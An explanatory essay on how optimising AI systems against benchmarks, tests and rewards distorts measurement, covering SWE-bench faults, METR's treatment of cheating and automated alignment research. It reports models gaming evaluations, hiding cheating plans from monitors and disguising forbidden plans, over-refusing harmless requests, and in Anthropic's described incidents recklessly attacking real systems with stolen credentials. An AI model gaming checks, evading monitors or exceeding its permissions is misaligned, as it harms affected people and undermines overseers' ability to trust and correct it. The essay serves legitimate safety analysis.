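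In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs that researchers had used to choose image-recognition models for almost ten years. They collected 10,000 new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Every model's accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set.

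The drop in accuracy seems to come mainly from the new photographs being harder, rather than from years of adaptation to the old ones. Recht and colleagues called the first effect a distribution gap and the second an adaptivity gap. Chance could account for only about 1 point. If adaptation were the main cause, newer models should have lost more, because they followed more rounds of tuning on the same test. Instead, models that scored one point higher on the old set scored about 1.1 points higher on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. When the researchers used only the easiest of their candidate photographs, they recovered almost the original accuracies.

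However, which model lost more depends on the scale. Accuracy fell from 56.5 to 44.0 per cent for AlexNet, an early model, and from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent for the best model. The best model lost fewer points, but its odds of a correct answer fell by a factor of 1.87, compared with 1.65 for AlexNet. There could therefore be a small adaptivity gap. The stable ranking is stronger evidence that choosing models by the old test picked better ones.

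In the same experiment, a slight, unintended difference in how people selected photographs lowered the best model's accuracy by about as much as the field had gained in five years. Developers can therefore trust scores more for ranking models than for predicting how often a model will be right.

### A leaderboard with private entries

Chatbot Arena is a public website where users put a request to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It converts the votes into a score for each model, and AI companies advertise their positions on its leaderboard. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the result they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release, and no private entries from academic laboratories.

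The researchers entered the same model twice under different names to see how much scores could differ by chance alone. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 10. By the earlier calculation, the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 20 points too high. The researchers don't know how much Meta gained because they couldn't see the private scores. Its versions presumably differed, so part of any gain would reflect Arena voters' real preferences.

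That preference may not carry over to other uses. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent. The model's win rate on a test that closely tracks the Arena rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but the model improved little on other tasks. Companies with many entries also collect more of this data, because they see the requests that users send to their models.

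Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the study began with complaints about how the site had treated the company's models. But the result with the two identical copies doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The researchers recommend that the site publish every result, including those for private versions, and suggest a limit of about three private versions per company at a time. If everything were published, the best of 27 versions might still have scored highest by luck, but readers would know how many had been tested.

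### Coding benchmarks with faulty tests

Faulty tasks were a bigger problem than luck on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real repair tasks that Qwen used to track its coding agent. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because the o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4 per cent), even though three experts had checked every task before the benchmark's release.

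In one task, the tests call a new function, "get_annotation", whose name doesn't appear in the task description. A programmer who repaired the program perfectly but chose another name would fail. Other tests check for repairs to bugs that aren't in the description. If the remaining 418 tasks are sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the faulty ones would score about 84 per cent, and the best published score had already reached 80.9.

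A model can pass many of the faulty tasks if it has seen the answer. The tasks come from open-source projects, and AI companies train on the code and release notes of such projects. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning included the later software version that introduced a setting the tests require but the description never mentions. OpenAI then used another model to question systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each reproduced the original fixes or exact task wording for some tasks.

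The audit doesn't show how much of any model's score came from memorization. It also covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it would have missed most tasks whose tests accept a wrong repair. But near the top of the scale, a company that picks the higher-scoring of two models might well be picking the one that memorized more. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

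On SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks, the best result rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. A mostly automated review counted 27.4 per cent and a panel of engineers 34.1 per cent. The automated review found that 4.1 per cent of the benchmark's tasks have tests so weak that incomplete repairs pass. Most of the other broken tasks have tests or descriptions that can make a correct repair fail. If all of those were impossible, no model could score above about 77 per cent, so the leading models must pass some of them. The models may have guessed or remembered the missing requirements, or the faults may have been mild. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

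### Why some benchmarks hold up and others don't

Kaggle kept the answers secret, used mostly large tests, and eventually revealed private scores that showed whose public scores had been lucky. These conditions limit how far selecting on a score can make it diverge from performance on similar items. Chatbot Arena had noisy scores and closely ranked competitors, and it let developers hide bad results. SWE-bench's answers were public, so models could learn them through ordinary training on public code, even if no one intended to cheat.

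Faulty tests are a separate problem from luck, and a larger benchmark doesn't fix them. If a builder makes 5,000 new tasks the same way as the original 500, about the same proportion will have tests that reject correct repairs. Models would then get similar scores on both sets, and a study like the one on Kaggle wouldn't reveal the problem. The Kaggle and ImageNet results show that a score can keep predicting performance on more items of the same kind, but they don't show whether those items measure what customers need. OpenAI needed several campaigns of expert review to check that.

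Faults in a benchmark that hardly mattered at first can also become important as models improve. When the best models solved a third of SWE-bench Verified, most of the difference between their scores came from sound tasks. Once they solved 80 per cent, few sound tasks were left to separate them, so faulty tasks had more influence on the ranking. This resembles the benign case of Goodhart's law, in which a score stops being informative among the best candidates, but those are the candidates developers pay most attention to.

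### A measurement that depends on how cheating counts

When a model cheats, the evaluator also has to decide what the attempt shows about the model's ability. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three rules for counting cheating attempts.

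| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

Each rule requires an assumption. Counting cheating as failure treats the model as unable to do the task honestly, although it may only have found cheating easier. Counting it as success mixes skill at software with skill at breaking tests. Leaving the attempts out would be neutral only if models cheated on a random selection of tasks, and they don't. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. According to The Decoder, only 5 of the 228 tasks are meant to take a person 16 hours or more.

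METR doesn't consider any of the three values robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research.

METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly. If OpenAI could detect cheating and the concealment of misconduct, it would probably also detect something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR partly credits OpenAI's policy of not training against the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), because such training would put pressure on the model to hide its intentions. METR says it might worry more if a future model showed much less misconduct, since that model might just have learned to avoid detection.

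### Rejecting models that fail or training models to pass

METR's concern applies to any test of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers want, including when its inputs suggest that nobody is checking. A developer can use such a test to discard models that fail, or to reward models in training for passing. Both are forms of optimisation, but they can have very different results.

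Suppose a developer's training methods produce an aligned model in 30 per cent of runs. An alignment test wrongly fails 5 per cent of aligned models and catches 80 per cent of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 runs, 285 aligned models and 140 misaligned ones pass. If the developer discards every model that fails, 67 per cent of those remaining are aligned.

Now suppose the developer adds the test to the training. If a misaligned model can learn to pass more easily than it can become aligned, training may raise the share of misaligned models that pass from 20 to 90 per cent and change nothing else. Then 630 misaligned models pass along with the same 285 aligned ones, so only 31 per cent of the models that pass are aligned. Passing is now almost no evidence that a model is aligned. Baker and colleagues (2025) observed something similar when they penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat.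 The model could learn to keep cheating without writing the plans down.

In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, discarding models that fail a test is pure selection, and the resulting error is regressional Goodhart. Discarding doesn't change the remaining models, so the test stays as accurate as when the developer measured it. Training models to pass the test is an intervention and can lead to causal Goodhart, in which the intervention breaks the link between passing and being aligned.

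Discarding models works only if some of the training methods succeed. If only 1 per cent of runs are aligned, the same test raises the aligned share among models that pass to less than 5 per cent. It also matters whether the runs succeed or fail independently. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that all the methods work and a 70 per cent chance that none do. A developer who keeps training new models until one passes will eventually get one, but it will have only a 30 per cent chance of being aligned. The discarded models are then the most useful evidence about whether the one that passes is aligned. A model that passes on the first attempt has a 67 per cent chance of being aligned, but one that passes after a single failure has only an 11 per cent chance.

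The contrast between the two uses is less sharp in real development. When a model fails, most developers look at what went wrong and choose the next method accordingly, so information from the test gradually enters the design. If this raised the share of misaligned models that pass from 20 to 41 per cent, only half of the models that pass would be aligned. This kind of selection is still much weaker than training, which adjusts a model towards passing at every step. Developers of ordinary machine learning systems have found that such selection causes little overfitting.

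Training on the test can also help, because it may turn misaligned models into aligned ones. The table shows how much of this would be needed, assuming that aligned models pass 95 per cent of the time in every case.

| Use of the test | Aligned share of all runs | Misaligned models that pass | Aligned share of models that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard failures | 30% | 20% | 67% |
| Train to pass | 30% | 90% | 31% |
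| Train to pass | 50% | 90% | 51% |
| Train to pass | 66% | 90% | 67% |
| Train to pass | 80% | 90% | 81% |

Training has to raise the share of aligned models from 30 to about 66 per cent to do as well as discarding the models that fail. But training is cheaper, because a developer who discards failures needs 2.4 runs on average to get one model that passes, and a run of a leading model may be too expensive to repeat.

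An increase of that size is most plausible early in training, when a model is too weak to fake good behaviour and its habits are still forming. Late in training, a capable model may pass the test easily whatever its aims. The effect also depends on what the test rewards. If it rewards admitting few mistakes, for example, training could make matters worse by favouring a dishonest model over a well-meaning one that reports its errors.

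The online essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* defends training on proxies for good behaviour and describes current language models as "pretty aligned in some important ways". This is a fair point, since developers produced today's assistants largely through such training. But most of the evidence that these assistants are aligned comes from how they behave in tests and ordinary use, which wouldn't reveal a model that had only learned to appear aligned.

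A developer can also train on one test and hold out another. In the example, suppose training has raised misaligned models' pass rate on the trained test to 90 per cent, while the held-out test still catches 80 per cent of them. Then 68 per cent of the models that pass both tests are aligned. If the training also raises misaligned models' pass rate on the held-out test to 90 per cent, that figure is 32 per cent. A held-out test is therefore less useful the more its weaknesses resemble those of the tests used in training, and a developer can investigate that resemblance only by experiment.

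### When AI systems run the development loop

AI agents can now repeat the cycle of proposing, training and testing far faster than people can, which increases the selection pressure on test scores. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built "automated alignment researchers" from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten problems to reduce in small open models, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the earlier results, designed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip and received a score. The agents produced roughly 150 scored methods per problem.

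The researchers expected the agents to exploit any weakness in the scoring, so they used several safeguards. Each score came from three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect result a method had closed, then combined these shares with a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score than an ordinary average does. A method that closes 90 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 5 per cent on two others has an ordinary average of 33 per cent but a geometric mean of 13 per cent. A method that closes 30 per cent on all three scores 30 per cent on both measures. The researchers also disqualified methods that significantly weakened the model's general abilities.

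The agents never saw the benchmark questions and weren't told that another, held-out benchmark existed. Before each training run, a monitoring model read the agent's code and rejected any that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. Each agent also had to describe its method in writing before seeing any results, so that it couldn't invent a justification afterwards.

For all ten problems, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They generally did better in Petri, an audit in which another AI model tries to provoke misbehaviour over up to five exchanges. The Petri result is the least affected by selection, because the researchers had used the held-out benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to audit but had not used Petri to select any.

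These gains depended on using several benchmarks at once. One team of agents targeted a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes. The winning method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that benchmark, but on two other prompt-injection benchmarks it closed the gap by 2 per cent and widened it by 12 per cent. The researchers then ran three teams on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful help from a model, and gave each team a different benchmark. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but the winning methods made almost no difference on average on benchmarks the teams had not seen.

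A model can also score well on a single jailbreak benchmark by refusing everything. On one such benchmark, methods the researchers rejected for excessive refusal had closed 95 per cent of the gap, compared with 43 per cent for the methods they accepted. In the worst case, a model complied with only 6 per cent of harmless requests. Gains from optimising for one narrow test did not carry over to similar held-out tests, while gains from optimising for several varied tests did.

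Even with several benchmarks, a higher score was not always desirable. For two of the problems, the researchers audited methods from different points in the ranking.

| Petri score (lower is safer) | Untrained model | Near the bottom | 10th percentile | Near the middle | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

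Methods in the middle of the ranking achieved almost all the improvement, and the long search for higher-ranked ones added little. On deception, a method that barely improved benchmark scores left the model significantly worse than no training did. Chen and colleagues caution that four methods per problem are too few to show whether the gains level off. If they do, the benchmarks may provide no further useful signal, or the small models may be close to the safest behaviour they can learn.

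The best automated methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favours the agents because each person had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, whereas the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores. Taking the best score biases the figure upwards, as in the example of twenty equal models, and the study's researchers acknowledge this.

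Some agents worked out how to exploit that bias. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent, as cheating. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In others, agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem, and it was a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked. The count includes only cheating that the monitor could recognise, and Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

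In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, in about 60 hours. The best set brought the model's Petri alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. This time the agent was optimising the Petri score itself. The researchers rejected methods that made the model more aware of being in a test or more likely to refuse harmless requests. But without an independent audit, the 65 per cent is weaker evidence of good behaviour than the smaller gains in the main experiment.

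Anthropic says it did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is where models learn to exploit their graders. This kind of search also needs a benchmark before it can start. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of alignment research has no benchmark because it depends on judgements that are hard to check. Even without deliberate sabotage, the agents could make systematic errors that neither they nor people notice, and developers would then be confident in a model that is not aligned.

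## When observed failures can correct an objective, and when they cannot

When raters, users or testers report a failure, developers usually change the reward, the tests or the training data and train again. Whether this brings the objective closer to the goal depends on which failures they can see, how soon they see them, and how the system responds to the change.

### An objective that leaves something out

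In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) describe a person who cares about several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in a robot's objective. The robot raises those attributes as far as it can. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources, so beyond some point the robot can raise one only by lowering another.

The problem can arise with only two attributes. Suppose a coding agent has 10 hours a week to divide between new features and security. The value of each kind of work is the natural logarithm of the hours spent on it, so the first hours add the most value. The goal is the sum of the two values, but the proxy includes only the value of features. The agent starts with 1 hour on features and keeps moving time from security to features.

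| Hours on features | Hours on security | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 | −2.30 |
| 9.9999 | 0.0001 | 2.30 | −6.91 |

The first few hours help because features had been neglected. After an even split, each further hour adds less to features and takes more from security. The proxy cannot exceed 2.30, the natural logarithm of 10, but the goal has no lower limit.

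Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any increasing proxy that omits at least one attribute eventually leads to a collapse like this if two conditions hold. The first is that a large enough change to the world in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every utility level u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set.) The second is that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. If a company guaranteed one hour a week for security, the agent would stop at 9 and 1, and the value of the goal would return to where it started.

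Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designer wants advertising revenue, high-quality engagement, diverse content and community well-being, and values their sum. Limited user attention keeps the sum of their squares at or below 100. A balanced system scores 5 on each, for a total of 20. A system that puts everything into revenue and engagement scores about 7.1 on each and zero on the other two, for a total of 14.1. Community well-being is much harder to measure than revenue, so designers have a practical reason to leave it out of the objective.

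### How regular updates repair the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person step in at fixed intervals. Each time, the person sees the state of the world and can keep the objective, replace it or switch the robot off.

To choose a new objective, the person needs to know each attribute's sensitivity, which is the benefit of a small increase divided by the resources it takes. In the coding example, this is the value of one more hour, or 1/x for an activity that gets x hours. At the start, an extra hour is worth 1 on features and 1/9 on security, so the person rewards features. If the agent moves one hour between reviews, the person can stop it at the even split, where the two sensitivities are equal and the goal is at its maximum.

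A faster agent is harder to correct. If it shifts three hours of work to features between reviews, the time spent on features rises from 1 hour to 4 and then 7, while the goal's value rises from 2.20 to 3.18 and then falls to 3.04. The person can reverse the last step by rewarding security, but never reaches the best split. If the agent can shift nearly nine hours before the first review, the goal's value may already have fallen to −2.30 by then. The theorem therefore requires the agent to change the world slowly compared with how often people review it.

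It also requires that the robot wastes no resources, so any hours it takes from security must go into features. Without this assumption, the robot might abandon security for a tiny gain in features. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the person's best protection against the worst case would then be to switch the robot off at once.

Forbidding the robot to change any omitted attribute would prevent the collapse too. With only two attributes, it would prevent any improvement as well, because the robot already uses all ten hours. With more attributes, the person can combine the two methods. At each review, they include the most and least sensitive attributes in the objective and require the robot to hold the rest constant. The robot then moves resources from where they matter least to where they matter most, and the process converges on the best possible state.

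The most demanding assumption is that the person sees every attribute at each review, including those missing from the objective. This is reasonable for a quality that people recognise easily but struggle to define, such as readable code. But if designers leave out community well-being because they can't measure it, they won't see it falling in regular reviews.

### Updating an objective during use

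The information bound from Marklund and colleagues applies to an objective that the developer fixes in advance. They suggest three ways to supply some of the required information after the agent starts working. The developer can give feedback while watching the agent act, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it may be able to learn from its environment what the developer wants. They don't prove that any of these prevents a catastrophe.

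In the simplified case with a million groups of outcomes, a designer who can wait until the attainable group is known has to cover only that group, which reduces the minimum from 2.3 million bits to 2.33 bits. But the information has to arrive before the agent acts.

Each route also has a weakness. Feedback corrects only what the designer notices. An agent asks useful questions only if it is uncertain about the parts of the objective that are wrong, and the ensembles that consistently overrated lists would have shown no uncertainty about them. An agent that maintains an energy grid could infer from the safety thresholds already in its environment that engineers want protective shutdowns, but it might still loosen the thresholds if it is rewarded for avoiding outages.

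Marklund and colleagues say that developers can usually patch a reward to rule out a failure once they have identified it. But there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Updating the reward is therefore most useful if failures turn up a few at a time and each does little enough harm that developers can learn from it.

### Collecting feedback as the model changes

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed why the timing of feedback matters in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using a reward model learned from comparisons between short clips of behaviour. They normally collected comparisons throughout training. When they collected them only at the start, the reward model captured just part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score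 any, so it played endless rallies.

Gans's three-output example helps explain this result. A developer who reads a sample of the original model's answers may well miss the rare bad output, C. After best-of-100 sampling, most answers are C, and a developer who reads three of them has only a 0.2 per cent chance of missing it. Optimisation makes the proxy's worst errors common, and new feedback can then correct them. This works only if the raters can tell that C is bad. If C is a poor fix with a persuasive explanation and the raters approve it, the new data will reinforce the error.

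Developers now often repeat the RLHF process, collecting comparisons of the latest model's answers and retraining the reward model on them. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using simulated preferences to measure the drift from the goal. Overoptimisation tended to decrease with each round as the reward models came closer to the true preferences, but the gains also got smaller.

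Restarting each round of training from the original model was reliable, but it limited how far the model could improve. Other starting points often left the model unable to recover from overoptimisation in an early round, even with a better reward model. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning can reinforce only the answers a model produces, so if the model has almost stopped giving good answers of some kind, training with a corrected reward will rarely reinforce them. A developer who corrects an objective may therefore also have to discard the model trained on the old one.

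The simulated preferences in this study always came from the standard that defined the goal. But human raters can be misled, and Wen and colleagues found that RLHF made wrong answers more convincing to them. Repeated feedback from such raters may teach the reward model their mistakes.

### Testing supervision where experts know the answer

To find out whether people would notice a model's errors, researchers can use tasks that experts can check. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposes this for a model that knows more about a subject than one group of people but less than a group of experts. The first group tries to get good answers from the model without the experts' help, and the experts then judge the results. Researchers call this "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups.

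Bowman and colleagues (2022) ran a simple version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants chatted with an unreliable model while answering difficult exam questions and questions about long passages they had little time to read. They did substantially better than the model or people working alone. They evidently caught some of the model's errors, but nobody was training it to get wrong answers past them.

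Later studies used a less trustworthy adviser. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) had people answer questions about stories they could not read in full. In one condition, a single adviser who had read the story argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. In the other, two advisers argued for opposing answers. People answered correctly 74 per cent of the time with one adviser and 84 per cent with two.

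Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as the advisers in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges reached 88 per cent accuracy with debate, compared with 60 per cent without help. When the researchers optimised the debaters for persuasiveness, judges became better at finding the truth. Wen and colleagues saw the opposite when they trained a single model to win approval. The results probably differ because a debater can gain by exposing an opponent's false claim, so the pressure to persuade also reveals errors.

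Debate does not help on every task. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found no benefit from giving readers one short argument for each side. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate generally beat a single adviser. It also beat letting the judge answer directly when the debaters had a text the judge could not see, but results on other tasks were mixed.

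Researchers can use these experiments to catch a failing supervision method before anyone depends on it. But the experiments need experts who know the right answer, so they can't test supervision on problems that no person can check. A method that works when the model has slightly more knowledge than its judges may not work when the gap is much larger.

### Four conditions for a correction

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, updating the objective works because the person sees every attribute, reviews the robot often, knows which attribute to reward next, and gets accurate information about the world each time. Developers can use these assumptions to judge whether a real failure will help them correct an objective.

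Developers have to see a failure before they can use it to correct an objective. If something goes wrong in one task out of a million, a test of 10,000 tasks has a 99 per cent chance of missing it. A product that handles ten million tasks a day will produce about ten cases daily, so release can expose failures that no practical test would find. But someone still has to recognise them. When the simulated booking assistant lied about a failed booking, its users could not see the error and gave the assistant good ratings.

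The failure also has to appear before it does serious harm. Developers can learn from ten absurd answers a day without much harm, but that isn't true of ten blackouts. If a failure can't be undone, developers need to see a milder version with the same cause first. A harmless failure with a different cause could lead them to fix the wrong thing and become more confident.

After observing a failure, developers have to trace it to something they can change. The flattering GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Ten changes between two versions allow 1,024 combinations, and testing each one might require a separate training run. Developers who can't test them all have to guess at the cause, and a fix based on a wrong guess may still remove the symptom for an unrelated reason.

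Finally, the repair must not favour failures that are harder to see. Suppose the person in the coding example starts rewarding security too, but has to rely on the agent's security report. Each hour the agent spends polishing the report looks like three hours of security work. The agent scores highest by spending five hours on features, five on the report and none on security. The new proxy reaches 4.32, more than the 3.22 that honest work could score, while the true score falls without limit as security time approaches zero. The person corrected a real omission, but in a way that gave the agent a reason to falsify the evidence.

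This can happen without any intention to deceive. Suppose a model has twenty faults and the developers' tests reveal ten of them. The developers repair those ten, but three of the repairs only stop the fault from showing up in the tests. The tests now find no faults, but thirteen remain. The developers can't tell this outcome from complete success without other evidence.

### The dispute over learning from failures

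Leading AI companies have built their safety plans partly on such corrections. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that judging an answer is generally easier than producing one, and that researchers can make steady progress once they can measure their progress. In his view, people now need systems aligned well enough to help with the next stage of the research, and don't yet have to work out how to align a superintelligence.

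Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argued that safety methods would be very hard to plan in advance and that researchers would need to develop them by trial and error on advanced models. It also warned developers not to rule out, without good evidence, the possibility that alignment is extremely difficult. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) described progress as a series of increasingly capable systems with no single leap. On that view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and they learn by releasing systems gradually.

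Critics accept that iteration fixes many problems but doubt that it fixes the most dangerous ones. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, who had led the 2017 work on human preferences, expected people to keep improving their proxies for a while as they noticed problems. As society grew more complex, he argued, the repairs would become too difficult to reason about. People would then have to choose repairs by trial and error and judge them by something easy to measure, so development would have the same weakness as training.

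John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) argues that people will probably survive any problem they can fix by noticing it and trying again, so catastrophes would come mainly from problems where this process fails, such as those people don't notice. He regards RLHF as an especially poor remedy because it rewards behaviour that looks good to people, which can include hiding problems.

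Holden Karnofsky explained in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022) why even careful tests might mislead. An AI system that passes every safety test may be safe or may be good at avoiding detection, like a cyclist who passes every drug test. People may learn how a system uses power only once it has some, as King Lear learned how his daughters would treat him only after he had given up his. Findings from today's weaker systems may not carry over to stronger ones, and some future abilities may be so unfamiliar that present experience offers little preparation.

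Wentworth's argument is more useful for deciding where to look than for estimating the danger. If iteration would fix 99 out of 100 serious problems, the remaining one would cause every disaster, even if disasters were very unlikely. Defenders of iteration can also reply that researchers don't have to wait for hidden failures to appear. Sandwiching exposes weak supervision while experts can still check the answers. Researchers can also create a failure on purpose and study it. When Anthropic simulated a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, none of eight production models carried it out, but a model trained to exploit its graders did so in 38 per cent of runs.

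Such experiments cover only failures that somebody has thought of, so they narrow the disagreement but do not settle it. Much depends on whether the worst failures of future systems will follow milder ones with the same cause, and whether people will recognise the milder ones in time.

### Narrower systems and simpler measures

In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, October 2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu blames recent incidents on developers repeatedly adjusting one general model to score well on narrow measures such as user approval, task completion and benchmark results. Each adjustment may add an ability while distorting the model's behaviour elsewhere. He compares the result to a car with an impressive engine but faulty steering and brakes, and argues that the incidents don't show models becoming too intelligent to control. To reduce the number of things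 that can go wrong, he proposes simpler metrics, which he thinks are harder to game, and applications limited to a single field, such as legal work.

The case for narrow applications is the stronger of the two. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, a system that can affect fewer attributes has fewer ways to damage the ones its objective omits. A legal assistant without internet access can't attack another company's servers, whatever it learned in training. Experiments in which cheating on coding tasks led to misconduct elsewhere also support the suspicion that training on one measure can distort the rest of a model. But a narrow system can still exploit its own score, as the boat-racing agent did by circling for points, even though all it could do was steer a boat.

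Simpler metrics are easier to inspect but may make matters worse, because they usually leave out more of the goal. When the automated researchers in the study by Chen and colleagues targeted one benchmark, their gains did not carry over to similar ones, and they did better when they targeted several at once. Acemoglu's two remedies work best together, because a simple metric omits less when the task is simple.

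Acemoglu's explanation also implies that more training on narrow measures should make models less reliable overall, and Anthropic's measurements don't fit a strong version of this. In tests designed to provoke self-serving reasoning, Claude Opus 5's average score improved from about 4.4 early in its reinforcement learning to 1.7 near the end, on a scale where 1 is best. Acemoglu offers his explanation as a suspicion, and he also asks whose goals AI systems should serve, a question that better measurement can't answer.

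### What Anthropic learned from its security incidents

The 2026 incidents are a test of how well the four conditions hold in practice. Anthropic found four cases in which its models attacked or broke into real systems during security evaluations. The models had been told there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

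Anthropic did not find all of these incidents quickly. An automated search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them but missed the earliest, from January, which staff found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. One of its existing monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions when it could read this reasoning and about 50 per cent when it could not.

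Anthropic's first diagnosis was also incomplete. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models had mistaken real targets for simulated ones. That diagnosis would call for little more than repairing the network settings. Researchers then replayed the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model's output noted a greater chance of real harm, but the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue the task.

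Anthropic's researchers could not trace the biased reasoning to a single cause. Mild forms of it appeared in training but did not become more common as training went on, so the rewards did not obviously encourage them. The researchers did identify one decision that had probably contributed. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. Training for the first included tasks that were impossible to complete properly, where the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. Training for the second left these tasks out and also penalised unnecessary questions to the user.

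The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the omitted tasks made models lazy. Anthropic released the second version and now considers omitting those tasks a mistake. Anyone who tried both versions could see the difference in usability, but the loss of alignment looked like noise in tests that did not cover the relevant situation. In a later experiment, Anthropic continued training a partly trained Mythos 5 with an average biased-reasoning score of about 5.2. The score fell to 4.1 in the released version and to 2.8 in a version with a wider range of alignment tasks.

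Newer models behave better in a simulation of the incident, though still not well. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so it is unclear what they would do in a real incident.

The improvement may be more than a better fit to the test. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely until it investigated the incidents, so the changes that reduced it were probably not aimed at that score. It will be harder to keep future changes independent of the score, because Anthropic has made the simulated incidents a standard part of its testing before release, and its developers will now see the results whenever they compare versions.

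### OpenAI's pauses and the release it shelved

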